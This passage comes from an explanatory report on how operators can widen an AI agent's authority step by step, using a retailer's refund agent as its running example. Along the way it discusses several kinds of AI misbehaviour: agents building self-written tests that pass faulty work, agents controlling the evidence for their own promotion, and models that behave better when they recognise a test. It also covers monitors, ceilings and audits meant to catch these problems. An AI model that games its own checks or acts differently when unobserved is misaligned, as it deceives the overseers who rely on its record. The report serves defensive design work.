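Trust levels tend to create this gap. At a lower level, large refunds often go to staff, so the agent's record contains few of them. After promotion, the agent has to handle these cases with little practice. The retailer can narrow the gap by having the agent propose an answer for each large refund, while staff still decide, and counting each proposal as an observation. But if only one refund in 200 is large, collecting 299 proposals at 100 refunds a day takes 598 days. Testing the agent on past large refunds would be much quicker.

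Separate records for each kind of task avoid a misleading overall success rate, but they require many more observations. If the retailer distinguished five sizes of refund, four currencies and three kinds of customer, it would have 60 categories and need almost 18,000 observations to get 299 in each. It therefore has to decide which differences are likely to affect the agent's success, and pool tasks that differ only in other ways. For instance, the size of a refund may matter less than whether the order used a discount code, but the retailer can't tell from the overall success rate.

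Even a modest change of subject can affect one part of an agent's work and leave the rest intact. Weber and Taneja tested a language model that imitated a professional's way of giving advice, and another language model scored its answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.957 on familiar topics and 0.930 on a new topic in the same profession. On the new topic, the score for clear and realistic next steps was 0.770 and the score for staying within safe bounds was 0.870. The other four qualities averaged about 0.985, so someone who looked only at the overall average could easily have missed the two weaker scores. A method that combined several draft answers brought the average back to 0.957. The test used about 40 requests, and Weber and Taneja report no margins of error, so the initial fall of 0.027 could be partly chance.

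### Evidence the agent produces itself

A coding agent often writes both a program and the tests for it. If it misreads the task, it may build the same mistake into both, even with no intent to mislead. For example, if it wrongly assumes that refunds should exclude sales tax, its program leaves out the tax, its test expects a figure without tax, and the test passes.

The value of a passed test depends on how often faulty work would also pass. Suppose 80% of an agent's changes to a program are sound, and sound changes pass 99% of the time. If someone else writes the tests and faulty changes pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a change is sound from 80% to 95%. If the agent writes the tests and faulty changes pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 81%. A record of a thousand such passes would look impressive but give very little information about whether the changes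 are sound.

Zhang and Zhang point out that tests, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would benefit from more authority, which gives the agent some control over its own promotion. They accept such evidence for deciding how much authority to use within a limit the user has already set, because it may well be informative about reliability. They don't accept it as protection against an attacker. A stronger security claim needs at least one thing the agent can't produce with its current authority, such as an evaluation under someone else's control, an outside certificate or a new approval from a person.

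An outside evaluator helps only if it has independent information. If a second model grades the refund agent by reading the agent's own case summaries, the agent still supplies the evidence. The retailer should instead take the amount paid from the payment system and the price from the order, and keep the tests where the agent can't edit them.

### What a good record is worth

The statistical methods described so far treat an agent's success rate as something the operator has to discover, like the bias of a coin. Economists who study reputation usually assume instead that a seller chooses how to behave, partly based on what a good record is worth. A seller may then behave well because the record is valuable, and stop when cheating would pay more.

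Suppose the higher trust level is worth 1 unit per action to whoever controls the agent's behaviour. Suppose also that staff detect every breach, meaning a deliberate abuse of the agent's authority, and return the agent to the lower level until it completes 299 clean actions. Whoever controls the agent then loses 299 units after a breach, so a breach that brings in 500 still yields a net gain of 201.

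In general, a breach that brings in *G* pays if

*G* > *dL*

where *d* is the chance of detection and *L* is the number of actions the agent spends at the lower level. Repeating the breach until staff detect it doesn't change the condition, because the repeated breaches bring in *G*/*d* on average before the loss of *L*. The table gives the value above which a breach pays.

| Rule after a detected breach | Actions at the lower level | If always detected | If detected half the time | If detected 4% of the time |
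|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return once the breach leaves a window of 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| New record, 299 clean observations, no decay | 299 | 299 | 150 | 12 |
| New record, effective evidence of 299, λ = 0.998 | 456 | 456 | 228 | 18 |
| New record, effective evidence of 299, λ = 0.997 | 757 | 757 | 379 | 30 |
| No return, with 10,000 actions left | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 400 |

The number 299 comes from a statistical argument about success rates and doesn't depend on the value of a breach. To deter a breach worth 500 units with a 4% chance of detection, requalification would have to take 12,500 actions, or 125 days at 100 refunds a day. Applying the same requirement to newcomers would make every honest agent wait that long. It would usually be better to detect more breaches, or to limit payments so that no breach can bring in more than 12 units.

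A record is also worth less when the agent has little time left to use it. If the retailer plans to replace the agent after 60 more actions, the agent can lose at most 60 units by being demoted. Rules that erase the record at every model update therefore weaken the agent's incentive to keep a good record just before each update.

### Decay and the incentive to behave well

When a breach wipes out the record, decay strengthens the incentive because it makes requalification slower, as the table suggests. If the breach instead stays in the record as an ordinary failure, decay makes it fade, and the agent returns sooner.

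Keeping every old success creates a different problem. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a long-lived seller whose customers can't see its actions, only results that partly depend on luck. Customers don't know whether the seller is committed to good behaviour or will do whatever earns it the most. In the working paper's example, a seller that customers trust earns 2 by behaving well and 3 by behaving badly.

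Cripps and colleagues proved that a seller of the second kind can't keep a reputation for commitment forever. Once customers are almost certain that the seller is committed, one more bad result hardly changes their minds, so a single lapse does the seller almost no harm. But the seller faces the same temptation repeatedly, and the accumulated lapses eventually reveal that it isn't committed. If customers could see its actions directly, the first lapse would give it away, and a lasting reputation would be possible.

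Suppose a bad result is four times as likely from a careless seller as from a committed one. After one bad result, customers who thought the two equally likely lower their estimate of the chance that the seller is committed from 50% to 20%. Customers who were already 99.9% sure the seller was committed lower theirs only to 99.6%. Similarly, if the refund agent's score has no decay, one failure after 10,000 clean refunds lowers its Beta mean by about 0.0001. With λ = 0.98, the same failure lowers the weighted success rate by 0.02.

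Cripps and colleagues suggest that for reputation to last in a model, something must keep renewing customers' uncertainty, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. Decay has a comparable effect in a trust scheme, because it stops a long record from making new failures irrelevant. This is a reason to use decay even when an agent's behaviour has been stable.

If customers can see only a short record, however, the seller can profit from rebuilding it. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, modelled a market where each new customer sees only what the seller did in the last few periods. In their model, customers gradually extend trust to an opportunistic seller even when they know it is opportunistic. These informed customers drive up the seller's reputation and benefit from it, while later customers who know less bear the loss. Liu and Skrzypacz call this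 a reputation bubble. Likewise, a retailer whose agent has a clean record over its last 50 actions might be right to trust the agent today but wrong to infer that it will be safe next month.

The two results support opposite policies on old evidence. Old successes should fade so that the agent's next action still matters, but serious breaches should stay on file. A system can do both by keeping serious breaches on a permanent record, separate from the decayed score.

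### Starting again under a new name

All these penalties depend on an agent being unable to escape its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed online communities where members can drop a name with a bad reputation and freely return under a new one. In its model, random pairs of players meet each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1.

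If names are permanent, the players can cooperate fully by punishing only those who cheat. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately but is 2 worse off in the next period, having to accept a loss of 1 instead of earning 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as no more than half the players leave each period. If new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

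The players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating forever once anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large community achieves substantially more cooperation than one where newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because other people can discard a bad record and start over.

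Starting every agent at the lowest trust level discourages agents from escaping a bad record under a new identity only if newcomers are no better off than agents with bad records. In Microsoft's scheme, an agent returning from quarantine would gain 300 points by taking a new identity. The protection comes from requiring a person to sponsor each new agent, provided someone checks what happened to that sponsor's previous agents.

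Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which makes each new name expensive. The community can then trust newcomers at once, but the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining. The second is an anonymous certificate that each person can obtain only once per community. For AI agents, the operator could attach the record to the vendor or the person responsible as well as to the agent, since a vendor or person is harder to replace than a software identity.

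### Where the comparison with sellers breaks down

The retailer saves staff time and the vendor keeps the contract, but the refund agent doesn't receive the 1 unit per action. The economic models therefore describe companies better than software. A vendor, for example, might neglect a version it is about to retire. The agent may have no memory of earlier sessions, no knowledge of its trust score and no preference for more authority, in which case a longer requalification period wouldn't deter it.

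The calculation doesn't apply to honest mistakes either, because nobody chooses to make them. The problem is worse when someone hijacks the agent, because the hijacker gains from the breach but doesn't lose the trust level, so *L* is zero for them. A long record gives the agent more authority, which only makes it a more attractive target.

Copies also complicate the penalty. If one model runs a thousand agents with separate records, demoting one after a breach leaves 999 at the higher level. Demoting them all would interrupt a thousand operators' work over what might be a fault in one agent's instructions.

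An agent's behaviour may still depend on whether it appears to be under assessment. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, so a model could learn to behave well in situations that look like assessments, even if it never plans for its future authority.

### Tests that models recognise

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent evaluators reported that some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to recognise a test. The ability varies between models, and recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from staged evaluations, so it doesn't show how often agents at work behave differently when observed.

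An operator can infer less from a clean record if the agent may be able to recognise tests. Suppose a retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is reliable everywhere, and a 10% chance that it is reliable only when it recognises a check and otherwise fails 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a reliable agent never fails. Both kinds of agent would pass 299 recognisable tests, so a perfect result leaves the second possibility at 10%, as would another thousand tests of the same kind.

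Sixty clean observations that the agent couldn't distinguish from ordinary work would be far more informative. An agent of the second kind has a 4.6% chance of producing them, so they would reduce the probability that the agent is of that kind from 10% to about 0.5%. The operator therefore needs to count how many observations came from conditions like those after promotion.

A record from supervised work may contain few cases where the agent had no sign of being watched, because having to wait for a person's approval is an obvious sign. Test cases that look artificial have the same drawback, and so might replays of old incidents, such as the ones OpenAI used before it restored its long-running model. Random audits are better in this respect. If the agent pays refunds and staff later choose some to check, nothing at the time of payment shows which ones they will choose.

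Audits can cover only situations that have occurred. If an agent has never had access to a payment large enough to be worth stealing, its clean record provides no evidence of what it would do with one, however carefully staff have checked everything else.

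## Other ways to widen autonomy step by step

In a ladder like AWS's, one score decides what an agent may do, so a distorted score gives the agent the wrong authority. An operator can rely less on the score by requiring a person's signature, setting a maximum level of authority in advance, testing the agent before it starts work, or giving each permission an end date. These methods can be combined, and each has drawbacks.

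### Separate skills and a signature

Weber and Taneja's framework, the Digital Apprentice, gives an agent a separate trust level for each skill. At the first of four levels, the agent only watches people work. At the second, it drafts work in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the third, it prepares outputs that take effect once a person approves them. At the fourth, it acts alone under continuous monitoring. The refund agent could therefore pay refunds by itself while a person still approved its replies to complaints.

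To start drafting, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on its correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. These windows don't overlap, which avoids the many extra chances that a rolling check gives a mediocre agent. The agent qualifies if:

1. its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
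2. the rate is also at or below a fixed limit; and
3. enough of its outputs reach an acceptable quality score, where the operator has a reliable automatic scorer.

Even then, the agent stays at its level until a person authorises the promotion. That person can consider factors that correction rates don't reflect, such as a sale starting next week. The system records the decision.

The system demotes a skill, without needing a signature, when its correction rate passes a limit or when incoming requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. The second trigger can take effect before the agent makes a mistake. For example, if the retailer starts selling product bundles, the refund agent could go back to needing approval when the first bundle is returned. To regain its level, the agent must qualify again and get a new authorisation.

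But the requirement to improve has an odd effect. Suppose each window holds 100 refunds, staff catch every mistake, and the limit is 3%. The table shows how often agents with a constant error rate would qualify.

| True error rate | Windows at or below the limit | Windows that are also better than three windows earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 86% | 39% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |

A perfect agent never qualifies, because it can't improve on a clean window. The requirement also halves a good, steady agent's chance of qualifying but hardly affects a poor one's. Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows to allow for normal variation, but variation still determines the outcome in most of these cases. If the rule required only a rate no higher than before, the perfect agent would qualify, and the chance of qualifying would rise to 59% for the 2% agent but only to 24% for the 5%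 agent.

Treating skills separately also slows progress on rare tasks. The agent needs four windows of 100 tasks each before it can show any improvement, which takes four days at 100 refunds a day but 80 days at five address changes a day.

The framework handles a fall in quality more carefully than most trust scores do, because it separates three causes. If the professional whose method the agent follows has changed that method, the operator gives the agent new examples. If the agent has become worse, the operator restores an earlier version and reviews more of its work. If the standard of judgement has moved, the operator revises the criteria and rescores old outputs. The stricter reviewer who joined micro1's interview checks in May would be an example of the third cause, so demoting the agent would have been a mistake.

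The pilot experiment on professional advice used 40 to 60 prompts per arm. Turning the professional's materials into structured guidance raised the average quality score from 0.717 to 0.957, while choosing the best of several drafts without that guidance reached only 0.780. The pilot didn't promote or demote anything, so it doesn't show whether the promotion rule selects the right agents. The paper gives no window length or correction limit for an operator to start from.

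### A ceiling that no record can raise

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the limit on the authority an agent can earn is a ceiling, a set of permitted effects that the user fixes in advance and no performance can enlarge. Whatever authority the evidence seems to justify, a monitor outside the agent keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The proof that the agent stays within the ceiling is short. For every action the monitor admits,

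actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step assumes that the monitor has correctly identified everything the action could do. The second holds because the monitor refuses any request outside the active authority, and the third follows from the intersection above. Evidence about the agent's performance appears nowhere in this chain. If someone forged 10,000 successful refunds, the agent's authority could rise to the ceiling and no further. With a ceiling of $50 per refund, it still couldn't pay $51.

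A ladder of trust levels offers much less protection without a ceiling. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce all the evidence it needs to climb the ladder, the operator can count only on the protection that the top level provides, whatever level the agent holds today.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Every action that matters passes through the monitor. An old payment interface that someone forgot to close would break this assumption.
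- The monitor's account of each request covers all its effects. An update could make the refund tool send customer details to an outside company, even though the request still reads "refund $30".
- An agent that delegates work can't hand on more authority than the ceiling allows.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

Even if all four hold, the proof doesn't show that an action is good. The agent could pay $50 to the wrong customer. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read orders and send emails could email one customer's address to another. Even with a limit on each refund, the agent could issue too many, so the retailer also needs a budget. Zhang and Zhang's model allows for one, as a maximum number of protected actions under each permission.

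Choosing the ceiling is the difficult part. Suppose the retailer receives 100 refund requests a day: 95 for $50 or less, four for between $50 and $200, and one for up to $2,000. The agent may make at most 100 payments a day.

| Ceiling per refund | Refunds left to staff each day | Most a hijacked agent could pay in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5 | $5,000 |
| $200 | 1 | $20,000 |
| $2,000 | 0 | $200,000 |

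Raising the refund ceiling from $50 to $200 saves $8 of staff time a day, at $2 per refund, and adds $15,000 to the loss on the worst day. It pays only if such a day comes less than once in 1,875 days, or about five years. Raising the ceiling again to $2,000 saves another $2 a day and adds $180,000 to that loss, so it pays only if the worst day comes less than once in almost 250 years. No retailer has records long enough to confirm a rate that low, so somebody has to set the ceiling by judgement.

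Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work. Their paper reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet on how often a reasonable ceiling would interrupt an agent.

### Testing before the agent starts work

A trust score depends on a record of the agent's work, and the agent makes its early mistakes on real customers unless staff approve every action. Certification tests the agent before deployment, and the tests can include situations that are rare or dangerous in real work. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe running a bank's customer-screening agent without letting it make real decisions. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then revealed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents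 from Vietnamese names.

Their method starts from an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. For each regulation, a language model writes at least one scenario where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should spot a violation. Rules with a numerical limit also get cases just above and just below it. For the refund agent, a 30-day returns policy would get one case with a return on day 30 and another with a return on day 31. Other scenarios are designed to trick the agent into breaking its rules.

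A second language model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets approval for deployment. A person has to decide on agents that pass between 80% and 95%, and the system blocks those below 80%. The certificate expires after a set period and applies only to one combination of code, model and ontology, so a new model requires a new certificate. Agents with more autonomy would face more scenarios and a higher pass mark.

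Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of writing the scenarios, across finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and banking and insurance in Vietnam. They used 1,800 scenarios, 125 regulatory requirements and 25 faults they planted in agents.

| Information used to write the scenarios | Requirements tested | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
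| Typical users and kinds of test | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The full ontology tested the most requirements, but only its advantage over the method based on typical users remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Testing more requirements didn't lead to finding more faults, since the full ontology caught the fewest. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the ontology method caught 51% and 56% of the faults, so the low result may have more to do with the model than with the method.

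No agent in the study reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal say a certificate should cover at least 95% of the applicable requirements, but the scenarios from the best method covered only about half. An agent could pass all of them and still break an untested rule. Tuan and Sanyal call their pass marks illustrative and haven't compared them with how often deployed agents cause incidents. Tuan designed both the ontology and the checklist used to assess it, and founded the company that develops the platform.

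The number of scenarios also matters. Each set in the study contained 30, so an agent would have to pass 29 to reach 95%. An agent that passes 90% of such scenarios in the long run would reach that threshold 18% of the time. If its vendor could resubmit it unchanged against new sets, it would have a 64% chance of reaching the threshold at least once in five attempts. A certifier should therefore use far more than 30 scenarios and count failed attempts.

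### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, which states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with given tools in a given setting. Their five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A refund agent certified at the fourth level would stop for a person's approval before consequential payments, while one at the fifth would never need approval.

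A government institute, non-profit or company would issue the certificates. The developer would supply a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The issuer would then run private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting, though the issuer could deal with minor changes faster.

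Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a required success rate, a user gives it approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. For example, a refund agent might need to get 95% of its tasks right. If it gets 91% right alone and 96% with approvals, it would belong at the fourth level. The result depends on the tasks as well as the agent. If the test included only simple refunds, the same agent might pass alone and count as fully autonomous.

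An outside body has less reason than the vendor to overlook a failure, and a retailer that buys agents from several vendors could compare them on the same terms. But the certificate covers only how an agent involves people, and an agent that asks before every large payment may still recommend the wrong amount. Feng and colleagues also point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something harmful, it may be about as risky as one that needs none.

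The certificates are still a proposal, and developers would have to disclose much more than they do now. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Developers could share this information with an issuer in confidence, but it would then be hard for outsiders to check the issuer's work.

### Permissions that run out

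The retailer can also give each permission an end date, a named responsible person and a list of events that reopen the decision. The agent's right to pay refunds up to $50 might last 90 days, or until the retailer changes the model, the payment tool or the returns policy. Unless the responsible person renews it, the agent goes back to proposing refunds for approval.

When an agent's authority has an end date, it expires unless someone renews it. Under most trust scores, an agent keeps its authority until someone or something takes it away, so the authority continues if people forget about it. An end date also protects against problems that the agent's record fails to show, because the authority expires even if the record hasn't got worse.

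The listed events cover changes the retailer expected, and the end date covers the rest. An unexpected change therefore has no effect until the end date. If it comes at a random moment, a 90-day permission continues for another 45 days on average. Under a transition envelope, any detected change that the envelope doesn't list suspends the permission.

A shorter period reduces that delay but leaves less new evidence for each renewal. If staff audit four refunds a day, they check 360 in 90 days. If all 360 are correct, that shows a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. In 30 days they check only 120, and even if all are correct, the failure rate could still be nearly 2.5%. The retailer would have to audit ten a day to hold monthly renewals to a similar standard. Otherwise the responsible person would be relying mostly on old evidence.

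Reviews also take time, and people may start to approve renewals without looking. A retailer with 30 permissions and a 90-day period faces about 120 reviews a year. It can set longer periods for permissions that can do little harm, such as reading orders, and keep short ones for payments. It should also avoid end dates during a sale, when an overlooked renewal would send every refund to staff.

### Limits on each action

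Some restrictions depend only on the action. The retailer can let any agent take actions that are cheap or easy to undo, and require approval for the rest. This works before an agent has a record, and evidence about the agent, whether good or forged, doesn't change which actions need approval.

The size of the limit follows from the cost of checking. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a check costs $2, and staff catch 60% of the mistakes. If a mistake loses the full amount, checking a refund of *v* dollars pays when

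0.02 × 0.6 × *v* > 2

which means when *v* is above about $167. The agent could pay anything smaller by itself. If staff caught only a fifth of the mistakes, checking would be worth its cost only above $500, and the retailer would do better to improve the checks than to raise the limit.

A hijacked agent can easily evade a limit on single payments by splitting $2,000 into 40 payments of $50, so the retailer also needs limits on the daily total for each customer and for the agent as a whole.

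Delaying some actions makes them easier to reverse. If the payment system held every refund for 24 hours, staff who discovered a hijack on the same day could cancel all the refunds it had caused. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, which may be reasonable for large refunds but annoying for small ones. Emails can be delayed in the same way, but nobody can recall them once they are sent.

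Software can easily enforce a rule about amounts, but not a rule about meaning. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) therefore combines fixed rules with judgements by a language model. In its example, an agent drafts replies to customers' emails and a person approves them. Fixed rules can block actions that are always forbidden, while a model assesses ambiguous ones, such as a reply that might promise compensation. The model's checks are weaker because a misleading message may fool it. The example is an illustration, and Cheng and colleagues don't test it.

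The main drawback of fixed limits is that they don't rise when an agent does good work. An agent with 10,000 correct refunds needs approval as often as a new one. The retailer can let a good record raise the limit, as long as the total stays below a ceiling that the record can't raise.

### Trust without a scheme

Most people who use agents follow none of these rules. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, as noted earlier, that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns, while users with around ten sessions interrupted 5%.

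Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, though experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked the agent would have stopped using it.

A trust scheme would promote an agent based on its results, whereas the study measures how trust changes with the time people have spent using the agent. Better results and longer use may go together. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But users don't appear to reset their trust when the agent changes. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and the growth was smooth even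 when new models appeared.

The study also looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, although complex tasks would normally call for more supervision. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for just those would interrupt a typical agent about once in 125 actions. The refund agent would gain less from this rule, because most of its actions pay out money.

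Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications. It tended to overestimate how often people were involved and couldn't tell real work from tests. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where users can often check the result by running it, so trust may develop differently in a refund department.

Later figures give less reason to trust informal supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users do look more closely at the agent's proposed plans, rejecting 39% of them.

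Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a specially built environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is still large.

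If the retailer's staff caught 13.6% of mistakes, the refund size at which checking pays for itself would rise from $167 to about $735. Refund staff do different work from the testers, so the retailer should plant mistakes to measure how many its own staff catch.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check evaluates each action separately, regardless of how long the user has worked with the agent. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a simple demotion rule, but it returns the hardest cases to the people who missed most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

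The table compares these approaches. Its last column assumes that any technical controls work as intended.

| Approach | Evidence needed | Response to change | Harm that remains possible if the evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills with a signature | A low and falling correction rate, plus a person's authorisation | Automatic demotion after more corrections or unfamiliar requests | Anything the top level allows for that skill |
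| Fixed ceiling | Any useful evidence below the ceiling; none can raise it | Changes outside the transition envelope suspend the permission | Anything below the ceiling, as often as the budget allows |
| Certification by simulated scenarios | A high pass rate across many scenarios | A new model, code or ontology cancels the certificate | Failures in situations that no scenario covered |
| Autonomy certificate | An outside body's tests of how the agent involves people | The developer must renew it after changes to the agent or its setting | Poor work within the certified level, and mistakes that users approve |
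| Expiring permission | A responsible person's judgement at each renewal | Listed events reopen the decision; other changes wait for the end date | Anything the permission allows until it ends |
| Limits on each action | The cost of a mistake and of a check; no record of the agent | None, unless the operator revises the limits | Many small losses, up to the daily total |
| Users' informal trust | Personal experience with the agent | The user interrupts it or changes the settings | Anything the agent can reach through the user's account |
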